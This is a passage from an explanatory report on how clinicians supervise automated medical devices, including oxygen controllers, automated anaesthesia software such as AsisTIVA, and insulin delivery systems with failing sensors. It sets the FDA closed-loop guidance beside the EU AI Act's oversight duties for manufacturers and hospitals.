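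Without the controller, staff would probably have noticed earlier. If the inspired oxygen had stayed at 30%, the oxygen saturation would have fallen and the alarm would have sounded. If a nurse had been raising the oxygen by hand, the repeated increases would have been a warning. The FDA describes the loss of both signals and recommends that the screen show current and past treatment, with alarms where necessary.

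Suppose the controller can give at most 80% oxygen and is already giving 70% at 02:00. The low-oxygen alarm will sound only after the controller has reached 80% and the patient has worsened further, so the nurse's first warning would come when the device can no longer increase the oxygen.

An alarm on the treatment would sound sooner. If set at 60% inspired oxygen, it would sound between midnight and 02:00. If set to respond to a rise of 10 points in two hours, it would sound at 22:00, but it might also sound after routine care that briefly lowers the patient's oxygen. Neither setting is clearly right for every ward. Showing the ratio or the oxygen trend beside the oxygen saturation causes fewer false alarms, but it helps only if someone looks at the display.

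### When the oxygen reading is wrong

The table assumes that the oximeter is accurate. The FDA asks manufacturers to establish how closely its readings agree with oxygen saturation measured directly in arterial blood samples in a laboratory, across the whole intended patient population. The FDA's closed-loop guidance does not mention skin colour, but a manufacturer could hardly do this without testing people with a range of skin tones.

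Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oximeter readings with arterial samples from hospital patients in the United States. When the oximeter read between 92% and 96%, the arterial value was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. They used the patients' recorded race and did not measure skin colour. The patients were not on automatic oxygen controllers, but a controller with a target of 94% would adjust oxygen to keep every patient's reading in that range.

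If an oximeter reads four points too high, a controller set to 94% will hold the patient's arterial saturation at 90%. A nurse adjusting oxygen by hand sees the same faulty reading, but may leave some margin above the target or react to the patient's laboured breathing. An accurate controller removes that margin by holding the reading closer to the target, which is an advantage only if the reading is right.

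This error is harder to detect than the masking in the table. With a constant error of four points, a decline would still be obvious, because the patient's true ratio would fall from 300 to 129 instead of from 313 to 134. But if the patient is stable, the inspired oxygen is stable too, and there is no trend to notice. A warning about poor signal quality may not help either, since an oximeter can give a wrong value even when its signal is clean.

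The most reliable check is an arterial blood sample. If it shows a gap, a clinician can raise the controller's target to compensate, but the gap may change, so the correction may be wrong within hours. In newborns, overcorrecting is also dangerous, because too much oxygen can damage the eyes.

### What the training should cover

The FDA wants manufacturers to include a training plan in their applications. The plan should teach users the device's role in the patient's care, the conditions that affect its performance, and which modes it can enter without a user command. Users should also learn to switch out of automatic control whenever the treatment looks wrong for the patient. This matters most for deviations, because the device will not prompt the user to step in.

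Users also have to learn to recognise when a control strategy is close to failing, which training on the alarms alone would not teach them. The FDA's example is a device delivering treatment at its maximum rate while the patient does not respond. In the oxygen example, a trained nurse would know to act before that point, because the controller had already used most of its range to keep the reading steady.

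The FDA guidance suggests simulation for the parts of the job that involve automation. Trainees may need to experience complacency, failed alerts and rare emergencies, and psychologists have tested this method in experiments. The FDA's recommendations are for manufacturers, so it has less influence once the device is on the ward. A hospital that cuts a half-day course to a 20-minute demonstration may be using the device with staff who are much less prepared than those assumed in its safety tests.

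### Evidence that somebody will step in

The FDA does not accept an instruction to watch for a hazard as sufficient on its own. If the label relies on a user to recognise a developing danger and prevent harm, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this adequately controls the risk. It should also verify that users can carry out the tasks expected of them in fallback modes that need a response. This request for evidence does more than anything else in the guidance to stop manufacturers from using the supervisor as an excuse for an unsafe design.

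For the oxygen controller, a test might connect the real device to a computer model of a patient with failing lungs. Nurses with the normal training would care for this patient and others, and the testers would record how many noticed the rising oxygen, and when. Telling the nurses that the test was about oxygen would make the result nearly worthless. The FDA recommends designing the scenarios and follow-up questions to detect complacency and automation bias.

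Such tests are usually small, so they are better at exposing a poor design than at proving that supervision is dependable. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA's general guidance on testing with users, recommends at least 15 people from each group of users. Even if all 15 nurses in a test notice a problem, the result cannot rule out that nearly one nurse in five would miss it. If the true miss rate were 18%, a group of 15 would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

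A simulation also cannot easily reproduce several months of the device working perfectly. The FDA accepts that errors linked to automation may be unpredictable and that manufacturers may need to test devices in actual use. Even during use, dangerous events are rare, and nobody can ethically cause one in a real patient to test whether the nurse is paying attention.

### Machine learning is mostly left for later

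The FDA says its closed-loop guidance is not intended to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and it advises manufacturers to discuss such designs with the agency. It does ask manufacturers to describe the model, how they trained it, and how well the patients in the training and test data represent the intended patients. This information is for reviewers, and the guidance does not explain how to give a nurse a useful mental model of an algorithm whose rules came from data.

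This gap is bigger for some devices than others. If a controller follows a dosing table, the manufacturer can print the table in the manual. If it uses equations for how the body handles a drug, the manufacturer can explain the main assumptions on the label. A learned controller may have no explanation that short, and one that adapts to each patient, like the imagined York pump, may respond differently from one day to the next.

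A second document, the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), could fill part of the gap. It covers what manufacturers of AI-enabled devices should submit and how they should manage the software over its life. Its appendices cover usability evaluation and include an example of a model card, a short summary of a model and its performance. In July 2026 the draft's page was still marked "Not for implementation". The FDA had put the final version on the lower-priority B-list of its guidance agenda, along with guidance on the human-factors information that manufacturers should submit.

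### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on both the manufacturer (the "provider" in the Act) and the hospital (the "deployer"). Three of its articles on high-risk systems concern the supervisor most directly.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the manufacturer to supply instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health. Where appropriate, the instructions must include performance for the specific groups of people on whom the hospital will use the system. For an oxygen controller, that could mean separate accuracy figures for patients with darker skin. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures and help users interpret the output.

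Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design has to enable them to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
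- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last item is hard to meet for a device that keeps a patient alive. A stop button on an oxygen controller is safe only if oxygen continues at a suitable level afterwards, so the manufacturer has to design a safe state, much like a fallback mode. The Act's item on over-reliance singles out systems that give people information or recommendations, but a supervisor can rely too much on a device that acts on its own by not watching it. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest aim, because a nurse can know about the bias and still accept a wrong dose.

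Article 26 requires the hospital to use the system according to the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A night-shift nurse who has to find a senior colleague before switching off automatic control arguably lacks the required authority. The duty to provide support could also cover staffing, although the article sets no ratio of nurses to devices.

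A hospital must also monitor the system and, where it controls the input data, make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the manufacturer and the authorities and suspend use. Suspending a device safely requires staff who can do the task by hand, which is another reason to maintain manual skills.

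### Whether the duties apply to medical devices

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to many medical devices, but not before August 2028, and EU lawmakers may yet change them. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs certification by an outside assessor called a notified body. Notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the high-risk rules now apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists medical devices among these products and says the previous date was 2 August 2027.

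If a system is already on the market when the Act's duties start to apply, they cover it only if its design later changes significantly. In 2029, a hospital could therefore have different legal duties for two similar pumps, one bought before the start date and one after.

During the negotiations, lawmakers disagreed over whether medical devices belong in Section A or Section B of the Act's list of product laws. The high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A, whereas Section B leaves the detail to the law for each type of product. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that a move to Section B would leave medical devices with a high-risk label but no meaningful high-risk obligations. The trade association MedTech Europe reports that the European Parliament wanted to integrate the AI requirements into the product laws, but that the Council, which represents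 the member states, prevailed. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the political agreement of May 2026 settled the question, and medical devices stay in Section A.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a separate revision of the medical device rules, would also change the list. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, the proposal would move medical devices to Section B and end the direct high-risk requirements, although the Commission could add specific rules later.

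On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's health committee adopted its position on this revision by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and device law, and asks the Commission for rules tailored to AI devices. It also wants healthcare institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote in its session of 14 to 17 December, before negotiations with the Council. The duties a hospital is preparing to meet in August 2028 could therefore change before then.

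### How the two approaches compare

| | FDA closed-loop guidance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Recommendations | Binding on medical devices from August 2028, unless lawmakers change it |
| Devices | Closed-loop devices with any kind of software | High-risk AI systems, closed-loop or not |
| Information | Tested conditions, a mental model, signs that limits are near | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, performance for particular groups |
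| Display | Mode, reasons for changes, limits, treatment given | Whatever people need to monitor, interpret, override and stop the system |
| Training | The manufacturer plans it | The hospital must assign trained people |
| Proof that users can intervene | User tests, if safety depends on intervention | No specific user test in the oversight articles |

The two sets of rules cover different devices. Automated eye screening has no closed loop, so of the two, only the AI Act applies to it. A controller that follows rules written entirely by people probably falls outside the Act, whose preamble excludes such systems from its definition of AI. European device law still covers that controller, but the Act's Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not. This boundary is odd for the supervisor, because a simple controller can hide a patient's decline just as effectively as one that learns.

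The definition of a safety component may cause disputes too. The European Union narrowed it in the Omnibus, whose preamble excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or performance optimisation. A manufacturer might argue that the AI in a pump only automates dosing and so is not a safety component. That argument looks weak if a wrong dose can kill, but the preamble also states that an AI system does not have a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product.

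The FDA guidance is more useful to a designer than Article 14 because it specifies what to show when a sensor fails or a device reaches its limit. Article 14 mostly describes what the overseer should be able to do. Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing European detail, but the preamble to the European Union's Omnibus cites their delay as one reason for amending the Act. The FDA guidance also has gaps. Eglovitch reports that GE Healthcare had asked for a format and examples for analysing the risks of each step in using a device, but the final version instead refers manufacturers to general guidance on human factors.

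European manufacturers object mainly to having to comply with both device law and the AI Act. MedTech Europe now sees the revision of device law as the critical opportunity to address its concerns. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, points out that a single procedure will assess a device under both laws. It adds that its members may need a new designation under the AI Act before they can carry out these assessments. If too few have it in time, the delay could keep useful devices from patients.

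Team-NB also argues that the choice between Section A and Section B makes no difference to the requirements on developers, because Section B would have transferred them into device law. That conflicts with Health Action International's warning, but the disagreement is partly about whose duties are affected. Device law applies mainly to manufacturers, so even if it reproduced every design requirement, the hospital's duty to provide competent overseers with enough authority could disappear unless lawmakers added it separately, which the health committee now seems to want.

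The Omnibus has already weakened a related duty. Article 4 of the AI Act had required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. Organisations now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. The EU justifies the change by citing the burden on smaller organisations. Article 26 would still require training for the people who oversee high-risk devices, but not until August 2028. Until then, a hospital may meet all its obligations under the Act by running one short course on AI for its nurses.

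## Automated anaesthesia

General anaesthesia usually combines three kinds of drug: a hypnotic to keep the patient unconscious, an opioid to suppress the response to pain, and a muscle relaxant to keep the patient still. AsisTIVA, software from the Japanese company Nihon Kohden, adjusts all three during an operation. The anaesthetist supervising it is better placed than a ward nurse supervising an insulin pump, because the anaesthetist stays with one patient throughout and can take over within seconds. But the software sets all three doses from two measurements, and even an anaesthetist in the room may not notice when one of them is wrong.

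### How two measurements set three doses

According to the *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2022), a review by Japan's medical device regulator, PMDA, the software runs on an ordinary computer connected by cables to the patient monitors and syringe pumps. One monitor converts brain waves from a forehead sensor into the bispectral index, which runs from 100 (fully awake) to 0 (no electrical activity). The other stimulates a nerve four times in a row and counts the muscle's responses, from four (little relaxation) to zero (the deepest relaxation). *Anesthesia management using ROP-1680 AsisTIVA* (Kawanishi, Yonezawa and colleagues, 2025) gives the targets as an index of 45 and a count of one.

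As the concentration of propofol, the hypnotic, rises in the brain, the index falls along an S-shaped curve whose position differs from patient to patient. Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues (2023), in *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, explain how the software finds each patient's curve. It starts pairing index readings with estimated concentrations before the patient loses consciousness, fits a curve to the pairs, and reads off the concentration that should give an index of 45. It then sets the infusion rate to reach that concentration and keeps updating the curve. The software estimates the concentration from the amount the pump has delivered rather than measuring it, so the estimate is wrong if the drug is leaking before it reaches the patient.

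The opioid, remifentanil, is harder to automate because no pain monitor is in wide use. The software relies on the fact that the two drugs strengthen each other: the more remifentanil a patient has, the less propofol it takes to hold the index at 45. It fits this trade-off with the curve

y = c/(x − a) + b

where x is the remifentanil concentration, y is the propofol concentration needed, and a, b and c are constants for that patient. At first a little more remifentanil saves a lot of propofol, but the curve flattens towards b. Where its slope is −1, the patient needs √c more propofol than b. The software aims for the point where only 20% of that excess remains. Setting y − b = 0.2√c gives x = a + 5√c, where the slope is only −0.04. Another 1 ng/mL of remifentanil would then save just 0.04 µg/mL of propofol, so there is little reason to give more.

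The opioid dose therefore depends on the brain-wave index, although the index does not measure pain, and a false reading can make the doses of two drugs wrong at once. For the same reason, an anaesthetist who gives propofol by hand cannot leave remifentanil under automatic control.

A separate loop controls the muscle relaxant, rocuronium. After the first dose, the software waits for the count to return to one, records the estimated concentration at that point, and maintains it. The anaesthetist can switch this loop to manual without affecting the other two.

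### What stays manual

In the trial by Nagata and colleagues, automatic control began only after the patient was unconscious and the first dose of rocuronium had taken effect. The anaesthetist still places the breathing tube and manages blood pressure, fluids and transfusions.

The anaesthetist also changes modes manually around the start and end of surgery. The patient needs more opioid shortly before the first incision, and the muscle relaxant has to stop before the operation ends. Brain waves and muscle responses don't show that these moments are coming, but an anaesthetist can tell by watching the surgeons.

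*Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection from surveillance* (Ito, Mitarai and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to predict the start of surgery from ceiling-camera video. In 110 abdominal operations at Kyoto University Hospital, staff began covering the patient with sterile drapes a median of 7.7 minutes before the incision, long enough to raise the opioid dose. The researchers' software detected the blue drapes in 95 of 96 recordings, with a median error of 19 seconds. In two cases it reported draping far too early because staff were blocking the view. The researchers tested it only on stored video from one hospital, so for now the anaesthetist has to remember to change modes during one of the busiest parts of the case.

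### Ways out of the design envelope

Anaesthetists can tell before the operation that some patients fall outside the software's limits. Japan approved it for adults, but excluded pregnant patients, patients whose illness is a constant threat to life, heart and blood vessel surgery, and deliberate cooling during surgery. The trial also excluded patients having a nerve block or an epidural, which reduce the need for all three drugs. Nagata and colleagues say the system's stability with these techniques must first be verified, but the approved intended use does not rule them out. An anaesthetist who reads only that wording could use the software on patients the trial excluded.

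Other departures happen during the operation.

| What changes | What happens to automatic control | What the anaesthetist would see |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon uses an electrical cutting tool | Interference distorts the muscle count and can make the index unreliable | Signal quality drops during cutting; the count jumps although the rocuronium dose has not changed |
| Forehead muscles tense | The index reads too high and propofol goes up | The muscle-activity signal rises with the index; blood pressure may fall |
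| Someone gives ketamine, another anaesthetic | The index can rise although anaesthesia is deeper, and propofol goes up | The index rises soon after the injection, with no other sign of waking |
| The patient bleeds | The software may reduce propofol if the index falls, but does not correct the blood loss | Blood in the suction bottle, a faster pulse, falling blood pressure |
| The propofol line blocks or disconnects | The patient gets no propofol and the software orders more | The index rises along with the estimated concentration, which should lower it |

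Brain-wave monitors filter out some electrical noise, but Nagata and colleagues report that muscle monitors have no equivalent filter, and consider noise the main reason for poor control of muscle relaxation in some patients. The brain-wave monitor also gives a signal quality score, and the trial investigators treated the index as unreliable when this score was below 80. The score does not help with ketamine, which changes the usual relationship between the index and depth of anaesthesia but leaves the signal clean.

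The pump's pressure alarm should eventually detect a blocked line. A disconnected line offers no resistance, so the alarm may stay silent, and somebody has to look at the patient's arm. Seger and Cannesson (2020), in *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia*, point out that blocked or disconnected breathing tubing also distorts the carbon dioxide reading, a problem that a controller adjusting the ventilator could not fix. AsisTIVA does not control breathing, so an anaesthetist has to recognise the problem from the carbon dioxide trace.

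Staff can also set up equipment incorrectly. PMDA reports that, before intubating one trial patient, staff had set up the remifentanil and rocuronium pumps in reverse order. The trial analysis excluded this patient. With the pumps reversed, a software command for remifentanil, an opioid, would deliver rocuronium, a muscle relaxant, even if both pumps worked properly.

### From a false index to a wrong dose

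The numbers in this example are invented, but the software's responses follow the description by Nagata and colleagues. A patient has an index of 45 with a propofol target of 3.0 µg/mL. The rocuronium has partly worn off, and the forehead muscles tense. The monitor picks up their electrical activity along with the brain's, so the index rises to 62 even though the patient is as deeply unconscious as before.

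The software responds to a rise in the index by raising the propofol target, here to 3.6. It also increases propofol gradually when strong muscle activity makes the index unreliable. The false readings may enter the calculation of the patient's curve. A high index at a given concentration makes the patient look resistant to propofol, so the estimated requirement goes up, and the remifentanil target, which depends on that estimate, can change too.

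Several minutes later, systolic blood pressure has fallen from 115 to 85. A waking patient's blood pressure would more often rise, so the anaesthetist looks for another explanation and finds a high muscle-activity signal and a muscle count of three.

Rocuronium would relax the forehead and correct the index, but giving it immediately would be dangerous. Tense muscles can also mean that the patient is waking, and remifentanil can suppress the rise in pulse and blood pressure that usually signals this. More relaxant would then paralyse a conscious patient. The anaesthetist therefore first checks that propofol is reaching the vein, and looks at the raw brain-wave trace and the patient.

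Both checks suggest deep anaesthesia. The anaesthetist takes manual control of propofol and remifentanil, returns the propofol target to 3.0, treats the low blood pressure and gives rocuronium. The index drops to 35, which confirms that the patient had been getting too much anaesthetic. Automatic control can resume once the index has settled near 45 and the muscle-activity signal is low.

### The Japanese trial

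Nagata and colleagues ran the trial at five hospitals between March and September 2020. They randomly assigned 123 adults to automatic or manual dosing and analysed 119 of them. The patients did not know which they had received. An anaesthetist continuously monitored each patient in the automatic group.

An earlier version of the software had no safety mechanisms, so the team added several. Besides the responses to a rising or unreliable index, the new version has a minimum propofol target of 1.4 µg/mL, or 1.0 for patients aged 80 and over. It raises remifentanil at the first incision, gives an extra dose if the estimated need suddenly increases, and reduces the drug more gradually than before. All of these guard against underdosing. The approved dose limits, the alarms on the index and the muscle count, and the anaesthetist protect against overdosing.

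This choice had a drawback in one patient, whose index was often below 35, the bottom of the acceptable range, although propofol was already at its minimum. The device was in saturation, so only the anaesthetist could have lowered the dose further. Nagata and colleagues still consider the mechanism practical because it prevents waking during surgery.

The main result was the share of operating time in which sedation, pain control and muscle relaxation were all adequate. Sedation was adequate if the index was 35 to 55 or, when the signal was poor, if the anaesthetist judged it adequate. Pain control was inadequate if pulse and systolic blood pressure suddenly rose by 20%. Relaxation was adequate only at a muscle count of one.

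| Average share of operating time with adequate control | Automatic | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 87.2% | 65.2% |
| Sedation | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| Pain control | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Muscle relaxation | 90.8% | 72.3% |
| Sedation and pain control together | 96.1% | 89.9% |

Excluding muscle relaxation shrinks the 22-point advantage to about six points. Nagata and colleagues call relaxation less important than the other two and say that many operations do not need it to be constant. An anaesthetist who let the count drift to two near the end of an operation may have been managing the patient sensibly, but the trial counted that time as inadequate.

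The team had set out to show only that automatic control was no more than five points worse than manual control. They chose this modest aim partly to avoid worrying anaesthetists about their jobs. Patients woke after about nine minutes with automatic control and eight with manual, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The safety results are reassuring but limited, partly because only two patients in each group had severe systemic disease. At least one adverse event occurred in 54 of 60 patients in the automatic group and in all 60 in the manual group. The most common was pain after the procedure, which affected 48 patients in the automatic group and 55 in the manual group. PMDA's tables also show insomnia or delirium in eight patients after automatic control and two after manual. There are too few cases to attribute this difference to the software, but it deserves attention in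 later use.

Nagata and colleagues do not report how often anaesthetists intervened or why, though this information would be the most useful to a supervisor. When planning the trial, they assumed that 5% of patients would have to switch from automatic to manual control. They report one patient whose participation stopped during surgery.

### Automatic remifentanil in burn surgery

*Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration based on Analgesia Nociception* (Hureau, Caillau and colleagues, 2025) reports a French trial that counted interventions. It studied 52 adults having burns removed and skin grafted at Lille University Hospital between 2018 and 2022. Software adjusted the remifentanil for half of them, and anaesthetists adjusted it for the other half. Anaesthetists set the propofol by hand in both groups.

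The Lille software does not use brain waves. It uses the Analgesia Nociception Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and comes from small variations in heart rate. A low value suggests that the body is reacting to a painful stimulus. The software tries to keep the average between 50 and 75, but rules about blood pressure take priority. If systolic pressure falls below 80 or the pulse below 45, remifentanil stops. If pressure is below 100 and falling, the software cuts the infusion by this fraction:

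(previous pressure − current pressure) / (previous pressure − 80)

A fall from 100 to 90 halves the dose, and a further fall to 85 halves it again. An anaesthetist can work this out at the bedside and see why the dose has changed. Hureau and colleagues consider this necessary for safe supervision.

The software changed the infusion rate a median of 57 times per patient, compared with seven by hand, and used about 18% less remifentanil. Pulse or blood pressure went outside the trial's limits in 12 patients in the automatic group and eight in the manual group. Among these patients, it was outside the limits for a median of 4.2% of the time with the software and 19.4% without it. The software seems to have shortened these episodes, but the trial does not show that it prevented them.

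Anaesthetists interrupted automatic control in nine of the 26 patients to give extra remifentanil because the patient was reacting to surgery. They did this once in five patients and twice in the other four. So about a third of patients needed a person to notice a reaction that the software had not dealt with adequately. An engineer was also present in case the software malfunctioned, but it never did.

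The propofol results are more troubling. The anaesthetists were aiming for a bispectral index of 40 to 60, but the index was below 40 for a median of 51% of the time in the automatic group and 56% in the manual group. By the trial's standard, a typical patient in either group was too deeply anaesthetised for roughly 45 minutes. Hureau and colleagues acknowledge that anaesthesia was too deep overall, although propofol doses were similar to those in other trials.

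Anaesthetists could see the index throughout, and the protocol called for them to lower the propofol target when the index fell below 40. They changed the target a median of only four times per patient. The protocol may have been too slow for such short operations, since anaesthetists had to wait for the estimated concentration to reach each new target before changing the target again. They may also have accepted a low index in otherwise stable patients. Automating the remifentanil did not improve control of the propofol, so the trial does not support the hope that automating one drug frees people to manage another more closely.

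### What time in range can show

The Japanese and French results for sedation are not directly comparable, because time in range depends on where researchers set the limits. An index of 37 was acceptable in Japan but too deep in Lille.

It also depends on the sensor used to control the dose. In the tense forehead example, the software could eventually bring the false index back to 45, and those minutes would count as good control even though the patient was getting too much propofol. The Japanese trial reduced this problem by relying on the anaesthetist's judgement when signal quality was poor, but that check would miss a drug that alters the signal without reducing its quality. The index also does not show blood loss that the software is masking by keeping depth constant.

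An average can also hide a dangerous episode. Operations in the automatic group lasted 151 minutes on average, so the 3.6% of time without adequate sedation comes to about five and a half minutes. That could be ten brief deviations or one five-minute period of waking, which would matter much more.

Time in range is even less useful for judging supervision. An anaesthetist was watching in both trials, so the results reflect the combined performance of the person and the software. If an anaesthetist spots a disconnected line early, time in range stays high and the software appears to have managed well. Neither trial reported a software malfunction, so neither tested whether anyone would notice one. Testing this would require recording the cause of every takeover and how long the problem lasted before someone acted, or running a simulation with planned faults.

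### Who has to be in the room

Japan has about 11,700 anaesthetists and 2.38 million operations under general anaesthesia a year, roughly 200 for each anaesthetist. Nihon Kohden presented its software as a response to this shortage. PMDA accepted that it could relieve anaesthetists of some tasks but thought it unlikely to shorten their hours, because an anaesthetist must still be present.

The regulator, PMDA, also feared that the company's proposed name for the product, "Robotic Anesthesia Software", would suggest that a robot could replace the anaesthetist. The approved name describes software for "assisting" intravenous anaesthesia.

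Companies began promoting automated anaesthesia in Japan in 2023. That spring, the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists published guidelines with criteria for the hospitals and doctors that use it. As a condition of approval, Nihon Kohden must ensure that users are anaesthetists with sufficient knowledge and experience who follow these guidelines. They must have learned, through seminars or other means, how the software works, how to manage anaesthesia with it and what to do in an emergency. PMDA specifically wants them to recognise when automatic control cannot manage a patient, understand what doses the software has been giving, and switch to manual control.

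Use has spread slowly. As of February 2025, Kawanishi and colleagues listed three universities certified to use AsisTIVA: Fukui (where researchers developed it), Tokushima and Tohoku. The company must collect data on routine use for four years and eight months because the trial included few very ill patients and a limited range of operations.

An earlier machine in the United States, Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys, was meant to reduce the need for anaesthetists. It gave propofol for light to moderate sedation during examinations of the bowel and stomach. The FDA approved it in 2013 for adults who were healthy or only mildly ill. The team doing the examination could run it after training, but an anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available. Sedasys could reduce or stop the drug by itself if it detected signs of oversedation. Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in 2016 after poor sales.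 Seger and Cannesson wrote in 2020 that no fully automated anaesthesia system was approved for commercial use in the United States, though they expected automation to become normal in operating rooms within ten years.

### Does losing a manual task lower vigilance?

Anaesthetists who no longer adjust the pumps may lose skill, and they may also pay less attention to the patient. Tse, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping on Anesthetists’*, tested a similar concern about a simpler task, recording vital signs. Anaesthetists traditionally write these down at regular intervals, but computers can now record them automatically. The team expected automation to reduce workload but also to make anaesthetists less vigilant.

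Twenty anaesthetists at a Hong Kong hospital each took over a simulated leg amputation for 45 minutes. Ten had automatic record-keeping and ten kept records by hand. During the operation the patient reacted to the tourniquet and later bled. To measure vigilance, the researchers made the sound of a surgical suction tube, which can be an early sign of bleeding, six times and counted how many times each anaesthetist noticed it.

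Both groups detected an average of 56.7% of the sounds. Those with automatic records rated their workload at 34 out of 100, compared with 47 for those writing by hand. They spent 26% of their time on records instead of 34%, and their records were more complete.

Tse and colleagues conclude that automation brought these benefits without compromising vigilance, but the experiment was too small to establish that. Individual scores varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends about 30 percentage points in either direction. Automation could have made vigilance considerably worse, or better, without the experiment detecting it. The researchers also tested situational awareness by asking questions about the patient's condition, but they acknowledge having too few participants to interpret the answers. Participants normally used automatic records and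 had to be retrained to keep them by hand, which may have put the manual group at a disadvantage.

The simulation also included several critical events in 45 minutes. Tse and colleagues think complacency might arise in a wholly uneventful operation, but they did not test one. An anaesthetist using a reliable automatic system would spend most of the time in such conditions. Dosing also differs from record keeping. Writing down a blood pressure makes the anaesthetist look at it, but adjusting propofol by hand also shows how the patient responds to a change in dose. An anaesthetist who has not made those adjustments has less information to act on when the index suddenly reads 62.

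## Automated insulin delivery when the sensor or the tubing fails

An anaesthetist supervises one patient for a few hours, but a wearable insulin system runs day and night for years, and at home usually only the wearer supervises it. When the wearer goes into hospital, nurses and doctors have to supervise a device that they did not choose and may not be familiar with.

Most of these staff are not diabetes specialists. *A multi‐centre qualitative study of experiences of managing diabetes mellitus among adults* reports that 18% of people admitted to hospital in the UK have diabetes, and that 92% of those are admitted for another reason, such as a chest infection or orthopaedic surgery. More of these patients are likely to arrive wearing an automated system. Close Concerns' *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care* reports that the American Diabetes Association now prefers automated delivery for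 people with type 1 diabetes and for those with type 2 who take several injections a day or already use a pump.

### How the system sets the dose

A thin sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid around the cells. Its readings can lag behind blood glucose by up to 15 minutes, according to WTOP's *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026). The sensor sends these readings to a pump, whose software predicts glucose levels. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared* describes a system that predicts 30 minutes ahead, and the company says its software adjusts insulin every five minutes. The pump gives more insulin when predicted glucose is high and less or none when it is low. Most systems still need the wearer to enter meals.

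The insulin runs through tubing to a cannula, a short soft tube under the skin. Some pumps, such as Insulet's Omnipod, are pods that stick to the skin and need no external tubing. Both types hold only fast-acting insulin, so the wearer has almost no reserve if the flow stops. Without insulin, the body burns fat instead of glucose and produces acids called ketones. Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of ketones, can develop within hours in someone with type 1 diabetes.

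The software relies on a glucose reading and a log of the insulin the pump has pushed out. A faulty sensor makes the reading wrong, and a blocked or leaking line makes the log wrong.

### When the sensor reads 5 and the blood is at 14

In this example with invented numbers, a man with type 1 diabetes goes to bed with his pump's target set at 6.7 mmol/L. By 2:00 his blood glucose is 14, but the sensor reads 5. The software predicts that he will soon be too low and withholds insulin, so his blood glucose rises further. The screen shows a steady 5, which is within the usual target range of 3.9 to 10. Neither the high-glucose nor the low-glucose alarm sounds, because 5 is between their thresholds.

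With a correct reading, the pump would have given extra insulin. If one unit lowers this man's glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, he needs about three units on top of his usual background dose to get from 14 mmol/L to the target, but he is getting neither the extra insulin nor the background dose.

The outcome depends on the kind of sensor error. If the sensor is stuck at 5 mmol/L, the pump keeps withholding insulin and ketones build up. If the sensor always reads 9 mmol/L too low, the reading still rises with blood glucose, so the pump restarts insulin once the reading passes the target. It then holds the wearer's blood glucose at about 15.7 mmol/L while the screen shows 6.7. A stuck sensor is more dangerous overnight, but a constant error may go on for days because the wearer does not feel very ill.

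A finger-prick reading of 14 mmol/L reveals the fault at once. The man should wash his hands and repeat the test, since sugar on the skin can cause a falsely high result. The sensor's normal lag cannot explain the 9 mmol/L gap between the two readings. Even if his blood glucose were rising by 0.2 mmol/L a minute, which is fast, a 15-minute delay would account for a difference of only 3 mmol/L.

The other checks are less useful here. Ketones may still be normal if the pump has withheld insulin for only an hour or two, and if they are high, they show that he lacks insulin but not why. Looking at the sensor might show that it has come loose or that he has been lying on it, which can make a sensor read low for a while, but often there is nothing to see.

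The pump is unlikely to detect this fault by itself. It can detect a lost signal or an impossible jump, but a steady reading of 5 is also consistent with good control, and the pump has no second sensor for comparison. Once somebody has found the fault, the pump must stop using the sensor. Otherwise it will withhold insulin again after the man has corrected his glucose.

### The Abbott correction of November 2025

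On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a fault of this kind in some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, which could give falsely low readings. It traced the cause to one of its production lines. The action covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, and the company estimated that about half had already been used or had expired. Abbott had received 736 reports worldwide of severe events potentially linked to the fault, 57 of them in the United States, and seven reports of deaths, all in other countries.

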